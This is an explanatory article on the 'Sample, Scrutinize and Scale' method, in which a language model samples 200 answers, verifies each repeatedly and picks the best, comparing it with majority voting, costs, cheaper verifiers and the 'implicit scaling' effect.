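# Sample, Scrutinize and Scale: having a language model choose among its own sampled answers

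## How does the method work?

Sampling-based search is a way to get better answers from a language model without training it further. The model writes many answers to the same question, and a procedure then picks one. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) studied a simple version in which the same model writes the answers and chooses among them. It writes 200 answers, checks each one dozens of times, and returns the one that does best in the checks. All three worked at Google Research, and Zhao was also at UC Berkeley. The paper appeared online in February 2025 and in the proceedings of ICML, a major machine-learning conference, that July.

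A model that solves a hard question once in 200 attempts, on average, is of little use to someone who asks once. Over 200 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%, but someone then has to find the right answer among about 199 wrong ones. Tools can do this for some tasks. A proof checker can test a formal proof, and unit tests can catch most bad programs, but there is no such tool for a mathematics problem in ordinary prose.

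*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the resulting loss. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, answered problems from MATH, a standard set of mathematics questions. Going from 100 to 10,000 answers per problem raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the usual selection method that improved most went only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The gap has persisted. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) tested a learned selection method with small open models on 441 hard geometry problems, and the method closed only about an eighth of the distance between majority voting and a perfect choice.

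### Sampling, voting and the ceiling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one, so two runs on the same question can diverge early and reach different answers. Temperature controls how random the draw is. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, a model at temperature 0 always picks the most probable token, while higher temperatures can give more diverse results. Each sampled answer, together with its reasoning, is called a candidate.

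Suppose a model writes ten candidates for a question whose correct answer is 42. Three of them say 42, and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. Majority voting picks 42, even though the model is wrong 70% of the time. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this kind of vote under the name self-consistency, on the reasoning that faulty lines of thought are less likely to arrive at the same answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that voting can work for a model that is usually wrong, provided its wrong answers differ from one another. If four of the seven wrong candidates agreed on 40 instead, the vote would pick 40, and drawing more candidates from the same model would only strengthen that result.

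Accuracy under majority voting over k candidates is called Consistency@k. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k candidates is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes it as the score of an oracle that always picks the best of the k, so no selection method can score higher. If c of a model's N candidates for a question are correct, the estimate of Pass@k for that question is 1 − (N−c choose k)/(N choose k). With three correct candidates in ten, a random pair contains a correct one with probability 1 − 21/45, about 53%. The formula doesn't depend on how the wrong answers are distributed, so it gives the same result whether the majority vote succeeds or fails.

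Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference with Problem 11 from the second 2024 paper of the AIME, an American competition for strong school students. It asks for the number of triples of nonnegative integers a, b, c that sum to 300 and satisfy a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000. The two conditions together reduce to (100−a)(100−b)(100−c) = 0, so at least one of the numbers must be 100, and 601 triples qualify. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the Google model in the study, answered 200 times:

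| Final answer | Candidates giving it | Highest verification score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 601 (correct) | 1 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 11 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 14 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 124 | 0.36 |
| Nine other answers | 19 | 0.22 or lower |

A candidate that finds a = b = c = 100 and stops there will answer 1, which may be why so many candidates gave that answer. Because these wrong candidates agree, voting cannot pick the right answer. The single correct candidate still has by far the highest verification score, which is the share of repeated checks that judge a candidate's final answer correct. This example is hand-picked, but it shows how the method can find a correct answer that voting misses. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) gives two general conditions for success: the model must generate at least one correct candidate, and the verifier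 (whatever judges the candidates) must rank a correct one highest.

### The algorithm

The experiments used Gemini 1.5 Pro and its cheaper sibling Gemini 1.5 Flash, in the versions that Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024), in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*, announced on 24 September 2024. Zhao and colleagues did not train the models further, and the verifier had no outside tools and no answer key. The key came in only afterwards, for grading. Everything in the search itself consists of prompts to an ordinary model, and the standard settings are these:

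1. The model writes 200 candidates independently, at temperature 1.5.
2. For each candidate, the model runs 50 separate checks at temperature 1. Each check ends in a yes or no on whether the final answer is correct, and the average is the verification score.
3. If one candidate is clearly ahead, it wins. If several are nearly level, the model compares them in pairs, 100 times per pair, and the candidate with the most wins becomes the answer.

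The accuracy of this procedure is called Verification@k, here Verification@200. When the same model writes and verifies the candidates, as in the main experiments, this is called self-verification.

The temperature of 1.5 is fairly high. Google Cloud's *Experiment with parameter values* gives a range of 0 to 2 for both models, with a default of 1. The choice hardly mattered in this case. Zhao and colleagues tried four temperatures between 0.2 and 2.0 on 100 MATH training questions, with 20 candidates and 20 checks each, and the number of correct selections stayed between 79 and 82. By contrast, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* found that one of its models did best at 0.2 with a single attempt and at 0.8 with a hundred.

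The method checks each candidate 50 times because a single check is noisy, but even the average of 50 checks has some noise. If two candidates would each pass 90% of checks in the long run, and the checks are independent, the difference between their measured scores has a standard error of about 0.06. A lead of 0.05 is therefore very weak evidence that one candidate is better, so it makes sense to use a different kind of test for close calls.

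Sample, Scrutinize and Scale gives two different rules for when to compare candidates in pairs. In the pseudocode, every candidate scoring within 0.05 of the best enters the pairwise comparison. The accompanying text describes a narrower rule, in which the comparison happens when the three highest-scoring candidates are within 5% of one another and disagree on the final answer. At 100 comparisons per pair, three candidates make three pairs and 300 comparisons. On an easy question, twenty candidates could be near the top, which makes 190 pairs and 19,000 comparisons, many of them between candidates with the same answer. Zhao and colleagues probably ran something closer to the narrower rule, because the comparison prompt begins with a statement that the two solutions disagree. Taken literally, though, that rule would leave a tie between just two candidates to the raw scores.

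### Inside one check

Each check is a conversation of several turns, and the study's appendix prints the prompts. In the first three turns, the verifier rewrites the candidate as formal mathematics. It breaks the solution into lemmas (self-contained intermediate claims), states the question and the final answer together as a theorem, proves the theorem from the lemmas, and then proves each lemma. During this stage, it has instructions to "steel man" the candidate. If a step looks wrong, the verifier should look for an interpretation that makes the step work, note the doubt, and continue as if the step were right.

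Only then does the verifier look for errors. It goes through the main proof a sentence or so at a time, quoting each piece and redoing the work, and lists any suspicious claims. It does the same for the lemmas. Each suspicious claim then has to pass through a series of tests before it can count against the candidate:

- If the final answer does not depend on the claim, the verifier drops it.
- If the verifier can prove the claim after all, it drops it.
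- If the verifier cannot prove a corrected version of the claim, it moves on to the next one.
- Otherwise it puts the correction into the solution and works out the final answer again. If the answer changes, or the correction breaks the proof's whole approach, the error is fatal.

One fatal error is enough for a no. (In the printed order, the prompt with these tests comes fourth, before the fifth prompt has produced any suspicious claims from the main proof. The two appear to have swapped places.)

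As written, these instructions guard against false rejection (judging a correct answer wrong) more carefully than against false acceptance (judging a wrong answer correct). A candidate with clumsy reasoning but a correct answer should pass. This is deliberate, because only the final answer counts. But a candidate also passes if the verifier notices an error and cannot repair it.

The method rewrites answers before checking them because, Zhao and colleagues argue, the writing style that works best for finding an answer makes it hard to check. Models solve problems better when they reason step by step before committing to a claim, a format known as chain of thought, but the resulting text tends to digress. A formal proof is easier to check because each part states what it assumes and what it establishes.

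One example in the paper shows the benefit of rewriting an answer before checking it. The model was asked to count the rectangles inside a regular twelve-sided polygon. One candidate answer went through several formulas, reached 594 with little explanation, and divided by 3 to get 198; the correct answer is 315. The rewritten version stated the claim that a certain expression equals 594 as a separate lemma. When the verifier tried to prove that lemma, the expression came to 99.

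Another example shows that a verifier told to put a solution in its best form can invent a missing premise. In a puzzle about who lies and who tells the truth, one candidate solution included the baseless inference that Zara must lie because Jaxon does. The verifier's rewrite justified this by adding that Jaxon is Zara's neighbour, which isn't in the puzzle. This gave the wrong answer a tidier argument than it had before. But the invented premise appears in a short lemma, so the line-by-line reading has a fair chance of catching it.

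### Comparing two candidates

The verifier sees one candidate at a time in the 50 checks and two in the tie-break, which is also a long conversation. The model reads the first solution sentence by sentence, then the second. It lists the points where they disagree and traces each disagreement back to where the solutions first diverge, with instructions not to take sides yet. If the solutions use different methods and no two steps match, it looks for intermediate claims that contradict each other. In the last turn, it makes the best case for each side of each disagreement and decides which final answer is right. The prompts refer to main proofs and lemmas throughout, so the model probably compares rewritten versions of the candidates.

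Elsewhere in the study, Zhao and colleagues print two candidate solutions that show why comparing candidates can help. The question says that 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and asks how many daps equal 42 baps. Both candidates use letters for the units and derive d = (21/20)b. One then treats d and b as the sizes of the units, divides 42 by 21/20 and gets 40, which is right. The other treats them as quantities, multiplies, and gets 44.1. The second solution looks orderly when read alone, but comparing it with the first makes it obvious to check the step where they differ.

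The argument for comparing candidate answers rests on an earlier paper, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning on simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and asked five models to identify the first wrong step. GPT-4 did best but scored only 52.87% overall, while human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on the same material. The models were good at correcting a mistake when the researchers told them where it was. A disagreement between two candidate answers can substitute for that information and is easy to obtain.

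Comparing candidate answers is an imperfect way to find errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models still struggled to locate the error in a student's solution when given a reference solution, which is about the best comparison possible. The tie-break doesn't require finding the exact faulty step, however, only settling which of two answers is right. A more basic limit is that comparing two candidates won't reveal a mistake they share.

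### Discarding weak candidates early

At full settings, one question requires 50 checks for each of 200 candidates, or 10,000 checks, each a long conversation. This took too much computation on every benchmark except AIME, which has only 15 questions, so Zhao and colleagues first ran 10 checks per candidate and discarded every candidate with an average score below 0.2, meaning at most one yes in ten. If more than 15 candidates shared a final answer, they kept the 15 with the best preliminary scores and broke ties at random. The remaining candidates then went through the full 50 checks.

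The cut can remove a correct candidate, but usually one that was unlikely to win anyway. If checks are independent, a candidate that passes half of its checks in the long run has about a 1% chance of falling below the 0.2 cutoff, and one that passes 30% has about a 15% chance. The cap of 15 doesn't affect rare answers. On a question like Problem 11, it would reduce the 124 candidates that answered 1 to at most 15, while the only candidate that answered 601 would just have to meet the 0.2 cutoff.

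## How much did it improve results, and at what cost?

Zhao and colleagues ran the search on four sets of questions with known answers:

- **AIME:** the 15 questions of the second 2024 exam, including Problem 11.
- **MATH:** 500 questions from the standard set that Brown and colleagues also used.
- **LiveBench Math:** 200 questions drawn at random from the 368 that LiveBench offered in October 2024. They mix school competitions, olympiad proofs and synthetic exercises. LiveBench's makers keep adding new questions so that models are less likely to have seen them in training.
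- **LiveBench Reasoning:** 140 puzzles of three kinds. Zebra puzzles ask who has which attribute, given a list of clues. Web-of-lies puzzles ask who is telling the truth, and the rest test spatial reasoning.

LiveBench Math draws partly on the 2024 AIME, so the two sets may overlap. The table gives the number of correct answers. All rows except the last are for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Method | AIME (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
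| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Consistency@200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Consistency@1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| Verification@200 | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| o1-preview, one attempt | 7 | 428 | 131 | 95 |

Search beat majority voting on every set, but each score comes from a single run, because more runs would have cost too much. The evidence is strongest on LiveBench Reasoning, where search got 22 more questions right, a gain of about 2.7 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. The same calculation gives about 1.8 standard errors on LiveBench Math, 1.5 on AIME and 0.9 on MATH. Both methods answered the same questions, so these figures probably understate the evidence somewhat.

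Grading errors don't explain the gains. Gemini 1.5 Pro graded each final answer against the key, and people then rechecked every answer behind the Consistency@200 (voting) and Verification@200 (search) scores, agreeing with the model 99% of the time. On LiveBench Math, their corrections would reduce the number of correct answers by two for voting and one for search, which slightly widens the gap.

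### Did it beat o1-preview?

The paper's main result is that search lifts Gemini 1.5 Pro above o1-preview, a model from September 2024 that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. In the table, Gemini with search leads on all four sets, but by only one question on AIME, four on LiveBench Math and two on LiveBench Reasoning. At these accuracies, a score on 200 questions has a standard error of between six and seven questions, so a lead of four is weak evidence of a real difference.

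Gemini's lead over o1-preview is large only on MATH, where it is 39 questions. But Gemini scored 460 there with majority voting alone, against 428 for o1-preview, so it would have led without verification.

The o1-preview scores are uncertain. Zhao and colleagues took them from OpenAI's announcement and the LiveBench leaderboard, but report in a footnote that they got different results when they ran the model through OpenAI's API. On LiveBench Reasoning it scored 77% instead of 67%, or about 108 of 140 questions, well ahead of Gemini's 97 with search. On AIME it scored 26% instead of 44%, or about 4 of 15, which would widen Gemini's lead from one question to four. I therefore read the headline result as roughly level with o1-preview, except on MATH.

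### Which parts of the method helped?

Zhao and colleagues also ran the selection without the pairwise comparisons. The number of correct answers fell from 467 to 457 on MATH, from 135 to 125 on LiveBench Math, from 97 to 94 on LiveBench Reasoning and from 8 to 7 on AIME. The MATH result is worse than majority voting. The three best candidates for a MATH question had an average verification score of nearly 90%, so the scores alone did little to separate them. On LiveBench Reasoning, selecting by verification score alone gained 19 of the 22 questions that the full method gained over voting.

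There is less evidence for rewriting candidates before checking them. Zhao and colleagues tested this step by measuring how often the verifier misjudged a candidate, and did not report benchmark scores without the step. They used 1,080 candidates for 54 of the hardest MATH training questions and 120 candidates for six questions from the 2023 AIME. The verifier checked each candidate 20 times and rejected it if more than a set number of checks found an error.

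| Verifier prompt | MATH: false rejection | MATH: false acceptance | AIME: false rejection | AIME: false acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full version | 14% | 17% | 7% | 7% |
| Shortened | 17% | 17% | 7% | 7% |
| No rewriting | 16% | 18% | 11% | 12% |
| Separate conversation for each piece | 19% | 23% | 11% | 14% |

On MATH, leaving out the rewriting hurt results about as much as shortening the prompt, which removed instructions such as not to cut answers short. The effect on AIME was larger, but it is based on six questions. Splitting the check into separate conversations hurt results the most on both sets.

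The gains also varied a lot by type of question. This table gives the number of questions answered correctly, with Pass@200 as the ceiling.

| Task | Questions | Consistency@200 | Verification@200 | Pass@200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web-of-lies | 49 | 37 | 45 | 49 |
| Zebra puzzles | 46 | 23 | 31 | 45 |
| Spatial | 45 | 15 | 21 | 43 |
| Competition mathematics | 71 | 47 | 59 | 66 |
| Synthetic exercises (AMPS Hard) | 85 | 60 | 66 | 78 |
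| Olympiad | 44 | 11 | 10 | 20 |

On web-of-lies puzzles, search closed about two thirds of the gap between voting's score and the highest score possible from the sampled answers, but on spatial puzzles it closed only about a fifth. Across the three kinds of puzzle, Gemini produced at least one correct candidate for 137 of the 140 questions. Search chose a correct answer for 97 of those questions and a wrong answer for the other 40.

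The Olympiad task is the only one where search did worse than voting, by one question. In each question, the model gets a finished proof with its formulas removed and a numbered list of formulas, and has to match formulas to gaps rather than solve a problem. One printed example has a sequence of 36 numbers as its answer. Rewriting such a sequence as a theorem with a proof makes little sense. The prompts were the same for every benchmark, so the result is a fair measure of how the method does on a format that doesn't suit it.

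### Using a cheaper model

Gemini 1.5 Flash cost nearly 20 times less to run than Pro. Zhao and colleagues tried using Flash for the whole process, and also using it only to verify candidate answers that Pro had written.

| Candidates from | Method | AIME | MATH | LiveBench Math | LiveBench Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flash | One attempt | 2 | 407 | 96 | 65 |
| Flash | Consistency@200 | 3 | 440 | 92 | 84 |
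| Flash | Verification@200, Flash checking | 5 | 445 | 104 | 84 |
| Pro | Consistency@200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Pro | Verification@200, Flash checking | 7 | 456 | 119 | 84 |

The caption in the paper overstates these results. According to the caption, search beats voting for every choice of models, but Flash on its own scores 84 on LiveBench Reasoning with either method. The caption also states that Pro with Flash as verifier matches or exceeds Pro with voting, but on MATH the first scored 456 and the second 460. Using the cheaper Flash as verifier kept three of the four questions that search gained over voting on AIME and 9 of the 22 on LiveBench Reasoning, but gave almost no benefit on the two larger mathematics sets.

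### What did a question cost?

One check of an AIME candidate took about 13,000 tokens of output. Checking 200 candidates 50 times each therefore takes 200 × 50 × 13,000 = 130 million tokens per question, or about $650 at the public price of roughly $5 per million. The 15 AIME questions would cost nearly $10,000. Discarding weak candidates after ten checks cuts the output by about 70%, which lowers the cost to $200 per question, and having Flash do the checking lowers it to $12.

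Almost all of this money is spent on checking the candidate answers. The settings limited each response to 8,192 tokens, so generating 200 candidates takes at most 1.6 million tokens, or about $8. Majority voting costs little more than that, because it needs almost nothing besides the candidates.

Prices have since fallen a lot. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) lists a September 2026 price of $0.10 per million output tokens for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. At that price, 130 million tokens would cost $13.

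### What if voting had the same budget?

The study compares search and voting using equal numbers of candidates, but search also gets up to 10,000 checks. Voting might do just as well if the computation used for those checks went into generating more candidates instead.

Zhao and colleagues reply that voting stops improving. Going from 200 to 1,000 candidates left its score at 460 on MATH, gained two questions on LiveBench Math, and lost one on AIME and two on LiveBench Reasoning. On AIME, voting among 10,000 candidates did no better than voting among 50. This is fairly close to a comparison at equal token use, since fifty checks use at least as many tokens as 79 candidates, and the full AIME token budget would therefore cover at least 16,000 votes. I find this a good answer for very large budgets, although the 10,000-candidate test covers only 15 questions.

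*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* doesn't show how best to use a smaller computing budget. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When To Solve, When To Verify* by counting the computation for both candidates and checks. Their main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems. They trained a copy of the model as a verifier, using sample checks that the stronger GPT-4o wrote with access to the reference solutions. With 32 checks per candidate, this verifier matched voting with a quarter as many candidates. But each check could be twice as long as a candidate, so a candidate with its 32 checks could take as much computation as 65 unchecked candidates.

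Once they included that cost, verification needed 8 times the computation to match voting, and 128 times to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. Other models and tests gave the same general pattern:

| Model (writing and checking) | Test | Compute to match voting | Gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
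| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained verifier | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted only | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted only | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

These results fit with those of Zhao and colleagues. In both, verification overtakes voting only at budgets where more votes have stopped helping. Singhi and colleagues also found that verification helped most on hard problems, with relative gains of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH. They did not test pairwise comparisons, which accounted for all of Gemini's gain on MATH, so their multiples may not apply to the full method.

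Sample, Scrutinize and Scale also examined how to divide a budget between candidates and checks. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best number of candidates grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per candidate grew as the budget to the power 0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split has about 3.7 times as many candidates and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

### Cheaper verifiers

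Most of the computation goes into having the verifier write out its reasoning. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* by training a small 1.5-billion-parameter model to read a candidate and output a single number. Scoring 32 candidates this way took 2% as much computation as writing them. Having Heimdall, a specialised 32-billion-parameter verifier, write one check of each candidate took over 50% more computation than writing the candidates.

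On its own, the small verifier did worse than voting. With 32 candidates per question from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, picking the answer it scored highest gave 60.8% on AIME 2025, while voting gave 66.6%. Combining the two gave 69.1%. On LiveBench Math, the combination scored 67.8% and voting 67.0%. The largest gain over voting at any number of candidates was 5.1%, on AIME 2025. Written checks overtook the combination only when given more compute than roughly 35 candidates require.

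The combination that did best on AIME 2025 averages the scores of the candidates that share an answer, then subtracts a penalty that is larger for rare answers. If n of the N candidates share an answer, the penalty is 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1). This protects against a wrong candidate that happens to get a high score, but it can no longer find a correct answer that appears only once. On AIME Problem 11, the penalty for the single correct candidate would be 1.32, more than the highest possible verification score. The most common wrong answer, shared by 124 candidates, would lose only 0.02 from its average score.

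Buvanesh and colleagues kept written judgements but had the model score candidates in random groups of four. They drew 128 candidates per question and used no more compute than checking each one three times would take, whereas the original study checked each candidate 50 times. In tests on mathematics, code and puzzles with two small models, grouping improved accuracy by up to 7 percentage points over the strongest alternative. It could also match that alternative's best accuracy with 17–42% less compute. On code, though, all the methods reached about the same best accuracy.

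### Where the benchmarks stand now

The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Gemini 3 Pro led the *MATH 500* leaderboard run by Vals AI, an independent tester, in January 2026 with 96.4%, compared with 93.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro with the full search. Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 98.13% in April 2026. Vals AI has stopped running both tests on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

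On MATH, two testers' scores for the same model now differ by more than search gained over voting, which was 1.4 points. Vals AI gives GPT-5 a score of 96.0%, while Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* gives it 99.4% at its high reasoning setting, a difference of 3.4 points. LiveBench doesn't allow a simple comparison over time because its questions change completely every six months, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *LiveBench* page.

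AI agents can still improve a lot on longer tasks. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, they do software and other technical work through a command line, with up to eight hours per task. The benchmark drops tasks that the latest models all solve in five out of five attempts. In Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0* results, Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best score, 67.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra has 64.1%.

On this benchmark, models still score much higher with several attempts than with one. Buvanesh and colleagues report that going from one attempt to Pass@5 adds 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Claude Fable 5.1. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. If that is the right baseline for the 13.0-point gain, choosing perfectly among five attempts would raise its score to about 71%, above the best score Artificial Analysis reports for any model.

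In practice, selection recovers only part of that gain. Buvanesh and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro make eight attempts at each task in an earlier version of the benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, and judge summaries of its attempts in groups of four. Its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below Pass@8, even as they increased the amount of judging.

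## Why would sampling more answers make checking more accurate?

Adding candidates should make selection harder, because on a difficult question nearly all the extra candidates are wrong, and the verifier might score any of them highly. But a larger pool is also more likely to contain a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues expected these two effects to partly cancel out, and they tried to measure the harmful one separately.

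Zhao and colleagues looked only at ambiguous questions, those for which at least one of the k candidates is correct. Overall accuracy equals Pass@k times accuracy on ambiguous questions, so measuring only the latter excludes the benefit of being more likely to sample a correct answer. With a fixed number of checks per candidate, accuracy on ambiguous questions rose as k grew, even though it should have fallen. They call this implicit scaling and credit it with much of the benefit of sampling more.

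### How they measured it

The measurement used a simplified version of the method, with 50 checks per candidate and no pairwise comparisons. Because the verifier checked each candidate separately, the rise cannot come from a larger pool giving it more solutions to compare, an effect that Zhao and colleagues describe elsewhere as another instance of implicit scaling.

All the data came from one main run with 200 candidates per question. For smaller values of k, Zhao and colleagues drew random subsets of the candidates and checks, and averaged the results of 20 draws. As k approaches 200, the draws contain almost the same candidates, so their agreement is little evidence that a new run would give the same result.

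They also reduced noise by leaving out questions that majority voting over 200 candidates answers correctly, and questions on which 50 random candidates would very probably be all correct or all wrong. Based on the difference between Pass@200 and Consistency@200, this leaves at most 7 questions on AIME, 35 on MATH, 46 on LiveBench Math and 62 on LiveBench Reasoning. With seven AIME questions, a single question changes accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

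At k = 1, accuracy on ambiguous questions is 100% by definition, because the only candidate is correct. The curve therefore has to fall before it can rise, and the size of the rise depends on the value of k from which it is measured.

### Is it about better-written answers?

Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise in accuracy to the quality of the correct candidates. A verifier may reject a candidate that reaches the right answer but skips a necessary justification or makes a mistake that doesn't affect the result. Sampling more candidates makes it more likely that at least one correct answer comes with sound reasoning. On this account, stronger models should also be easier to check, because they write more rigorous solutions.

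This explanation is plausible, but Zhao and colleagues inferred the differences in quality rather than measuring them. The rise in accuracy does imply that correct candidates for the same question get different scores. If they all got the same score, a larger pool could only add wrong candidates that score higher. But the differences in score could have other causes, such as a writing style that the verifier scores higher for no good reason.

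Chance also affects the scores. If a candidate passes half of its checks in the long run, its score over 50 checks has a standard error of 0.07, and the highest-scoring of twenty such candidates would score about 0.63. Wrong candidates get lucky too, so chance alone doesn't favour the correct ones. A direct test would be to have people rate the correct candidates for rigour without seeing the scores, then check whether the ratings predict the scores.

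### Problem 11

Zhao and colleagues' main example of verification finding a rare answer is AIME Problem 11, a question about triples that sum to 300. Only one of the 200 candidates was correct. It scored 0.98, and the highest-scoring wrong one scored 0.76.

Suppose a smaller run draws k of these 200 candidates at random. Its chance of including the correct one is k/200, or 5% for ten candidates and 50% for a hundred. Verification picks the correct candidate whenever it is present, but voting almost never does.

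The chance of solving Problem 11 therefore grows in proportion to k, but all of this growth comes from Pass@k, not implicit scaling. Once the pool contains a correct candidate, accuracy is 100% at every k. There is only one correct candidate, so a larger pool can't supply a better-written one. Problem 11 may not be among the questions behind the implicit scaling result, since 50 random candidates would all be wrong 75% of the time, and Zhao and colleagues don't define "high probability".

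The success also involved some luck. If the model answers correctly 1 time in 200 on average, another 200 candidates would contain no correct answer about 37% of the time.

### What happens when the highest score wins

A formula from Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows when a larger pool should help. Let p be the share of a model's candidates for a question that are correct, and let H(y) be the probability that a random candidate scores no higher than y. With k candidates, the probability that the highest-scoring one is correct is

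P(k) = k · p · E[H(Y)^(k−1)]

where Y is the score of a random correct candidate and E denotes the average over such candidates. Any given candidate is correct with probability p. If its score is Y, it beats the other k − 1 candidates with probability H(Y)^(k−1). Any of the k candidates could be the winner, which gives the factor k.

As k grows, the winning score moves towards the top of the range, and P(k) approaches the share of correct answers among the highest-scoring candidates. How well the verifier ranks lower-scoring candidates then stops mattering.

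This version assumes that no two candidates tie. Iyengar also gives a version for scores that fall into bands, with random choice among ties. With only two bands it becomes

P(k) = [1 − (1 − t)^k] · a + (1 − t)^k · b

where t is the share of candidates in the top band, a is the share of those that are correct, and b is the share of the remaining candidates that are correct. The first term covers the case where at least one candidate reaches the top band, and the second covers the case where none does. Dividing P(k) by Pass@k gives accuracy on ambiguous questions.

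As an invented example, suppose 5% of the candidates for a question are correct, and that 20% of the correct ones and 0.1% of the wrong ones reach the top band. With 100,000 candidates, the top band would hold 1,000 correct and 95 wrong answers, so about 91% of it would be correct. The last three columns of the table give accuracy on ambiguous questions for this verifier and two worse ones.

| Candidates (k) | Pass@k | 0.1% of wrong answers reach top band | 2% reach it | 5% reach it |
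| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 30% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 44% | 30% | 18% |
| 200 | Nearly 100% | 82% | 34% | 17% |
| Limit | 100% | 91% | 34% | 17% |

Each column describes one fixed verifier. In the 0.1% column, accuracy rises from 33% to 82% although the verifier gets no better at judging any one candidate. With ten candidates, there is a 90% chance that none reaches the top band, in which case the choice is close to a guess. With 200 candidates, there is an 89% chance that at least one reaches it. "Verification becomes more accurate" is therefore a slightly misleading description of implicit scaling, because the selection becomes more accurate while each check can be as unreliable as before.

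The other two columns show how easily the benefit disappears. Accuracy levels off near 34% if one wrong answer in 50 reaches the top band, and if one in 20 does, a larger pool makes selection worse.

This also helps explain why Zhao and colleagues saw the largest gains when they increased both candidates and checks. The best wrong candidate on Problem 11 passed 76% of its checks. A candidate with that long-run rate would pass every check 76% of the time with one check, 6% with ten, and almost never with 50. More checks therefore remove such candidates from the top, and sampling more candidates adds correct ones. But more checks can't remove a wrong answer that the verifier accepts nearly every time.

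The formula treats candidates for the same question as independent. Iyengar warns that near-duplicate answers could bias it, especially in large pools.

The answers that a scoring method ranks highest can be mostly correct on one benchmark and mostly wrong on another. Iyengar combined many weak verifiers into one score to choose among answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, choosing the highest-scoring answer gave 86–93% accuracy with 4 to 64 candidates. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it gave only about 43%, less than the 46–49% from a single call to a randomly chosen judge model.

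### Does the effect appear elsewhere?

Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, nearly repeated the original experiment. They applied Zhao and colleagues' selection rule to the 30 questions of AIME 2025, with up to 256 candidates and 64 checks of each. They broke ties by choosing the shorter solution instead of comparing candidates, and they used a verifier, Heimdall, that they had trained for the task. Accuracy rose well above that of majority voting, which levelled off at 70%.

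The paper's own selection rule, which averages the scores of candidates that share an answer, did even better in large pools. At the largest settings, it solved 25 of the 28 questions for which the pool contained a correct candidate. With few candidates, it had solved nearly all such questions, so the gap widened as the pool grew.

Heimdall's three misses were all among the four questions that had a single correct candidate out of 256. It found the correct candidate for only one of the four, so Problem 11 looks like a favourable case. Shi and Jin's rule penalises rare answers, but at these settings the penalty for an answer that appears once is only about 0.015, so it probably didn't cause the misses. Shi and Jin attribute them to their trained model's weakness in spatial reasoning. Search also recovered the least on spatial puzzles among the three kinds in the original study.

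Buvanesh and colleagues found that the gap between Pass@k and the accuracy of a method called V1 widened as the number of candidates grew. V1 compares candidates in pairs and tends to pair those with similar scores. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, its accuracy was about 5 points below Pass@k with 8 candidates and 11 points below with 128. On problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, the gap grew from about 6 to 11 points. Using more compute for comparisons did not close the gap.

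The gap between overall accuracy and Pass@k can widen even with implicit scaling, if Pass@k grows faster than overall accuracy. This happens in the 0.1% column above, where the gap grows from 27 points at k = 10 to 51 points at k = 50, while accuracy on ambiguous questions rises from 33% to 44%.

With V1, however, accuracy on ambiguous questions almost certainly fell. It could have risen only if Pass@k had roughly doubled between 8 and 128 candidates, which is very unlikely given the modest gains in accuracy. Some of this decline could be the unavoidable drop from 100% at k = 1. Still, Zhao and colleagues reported a rise on the same measure.

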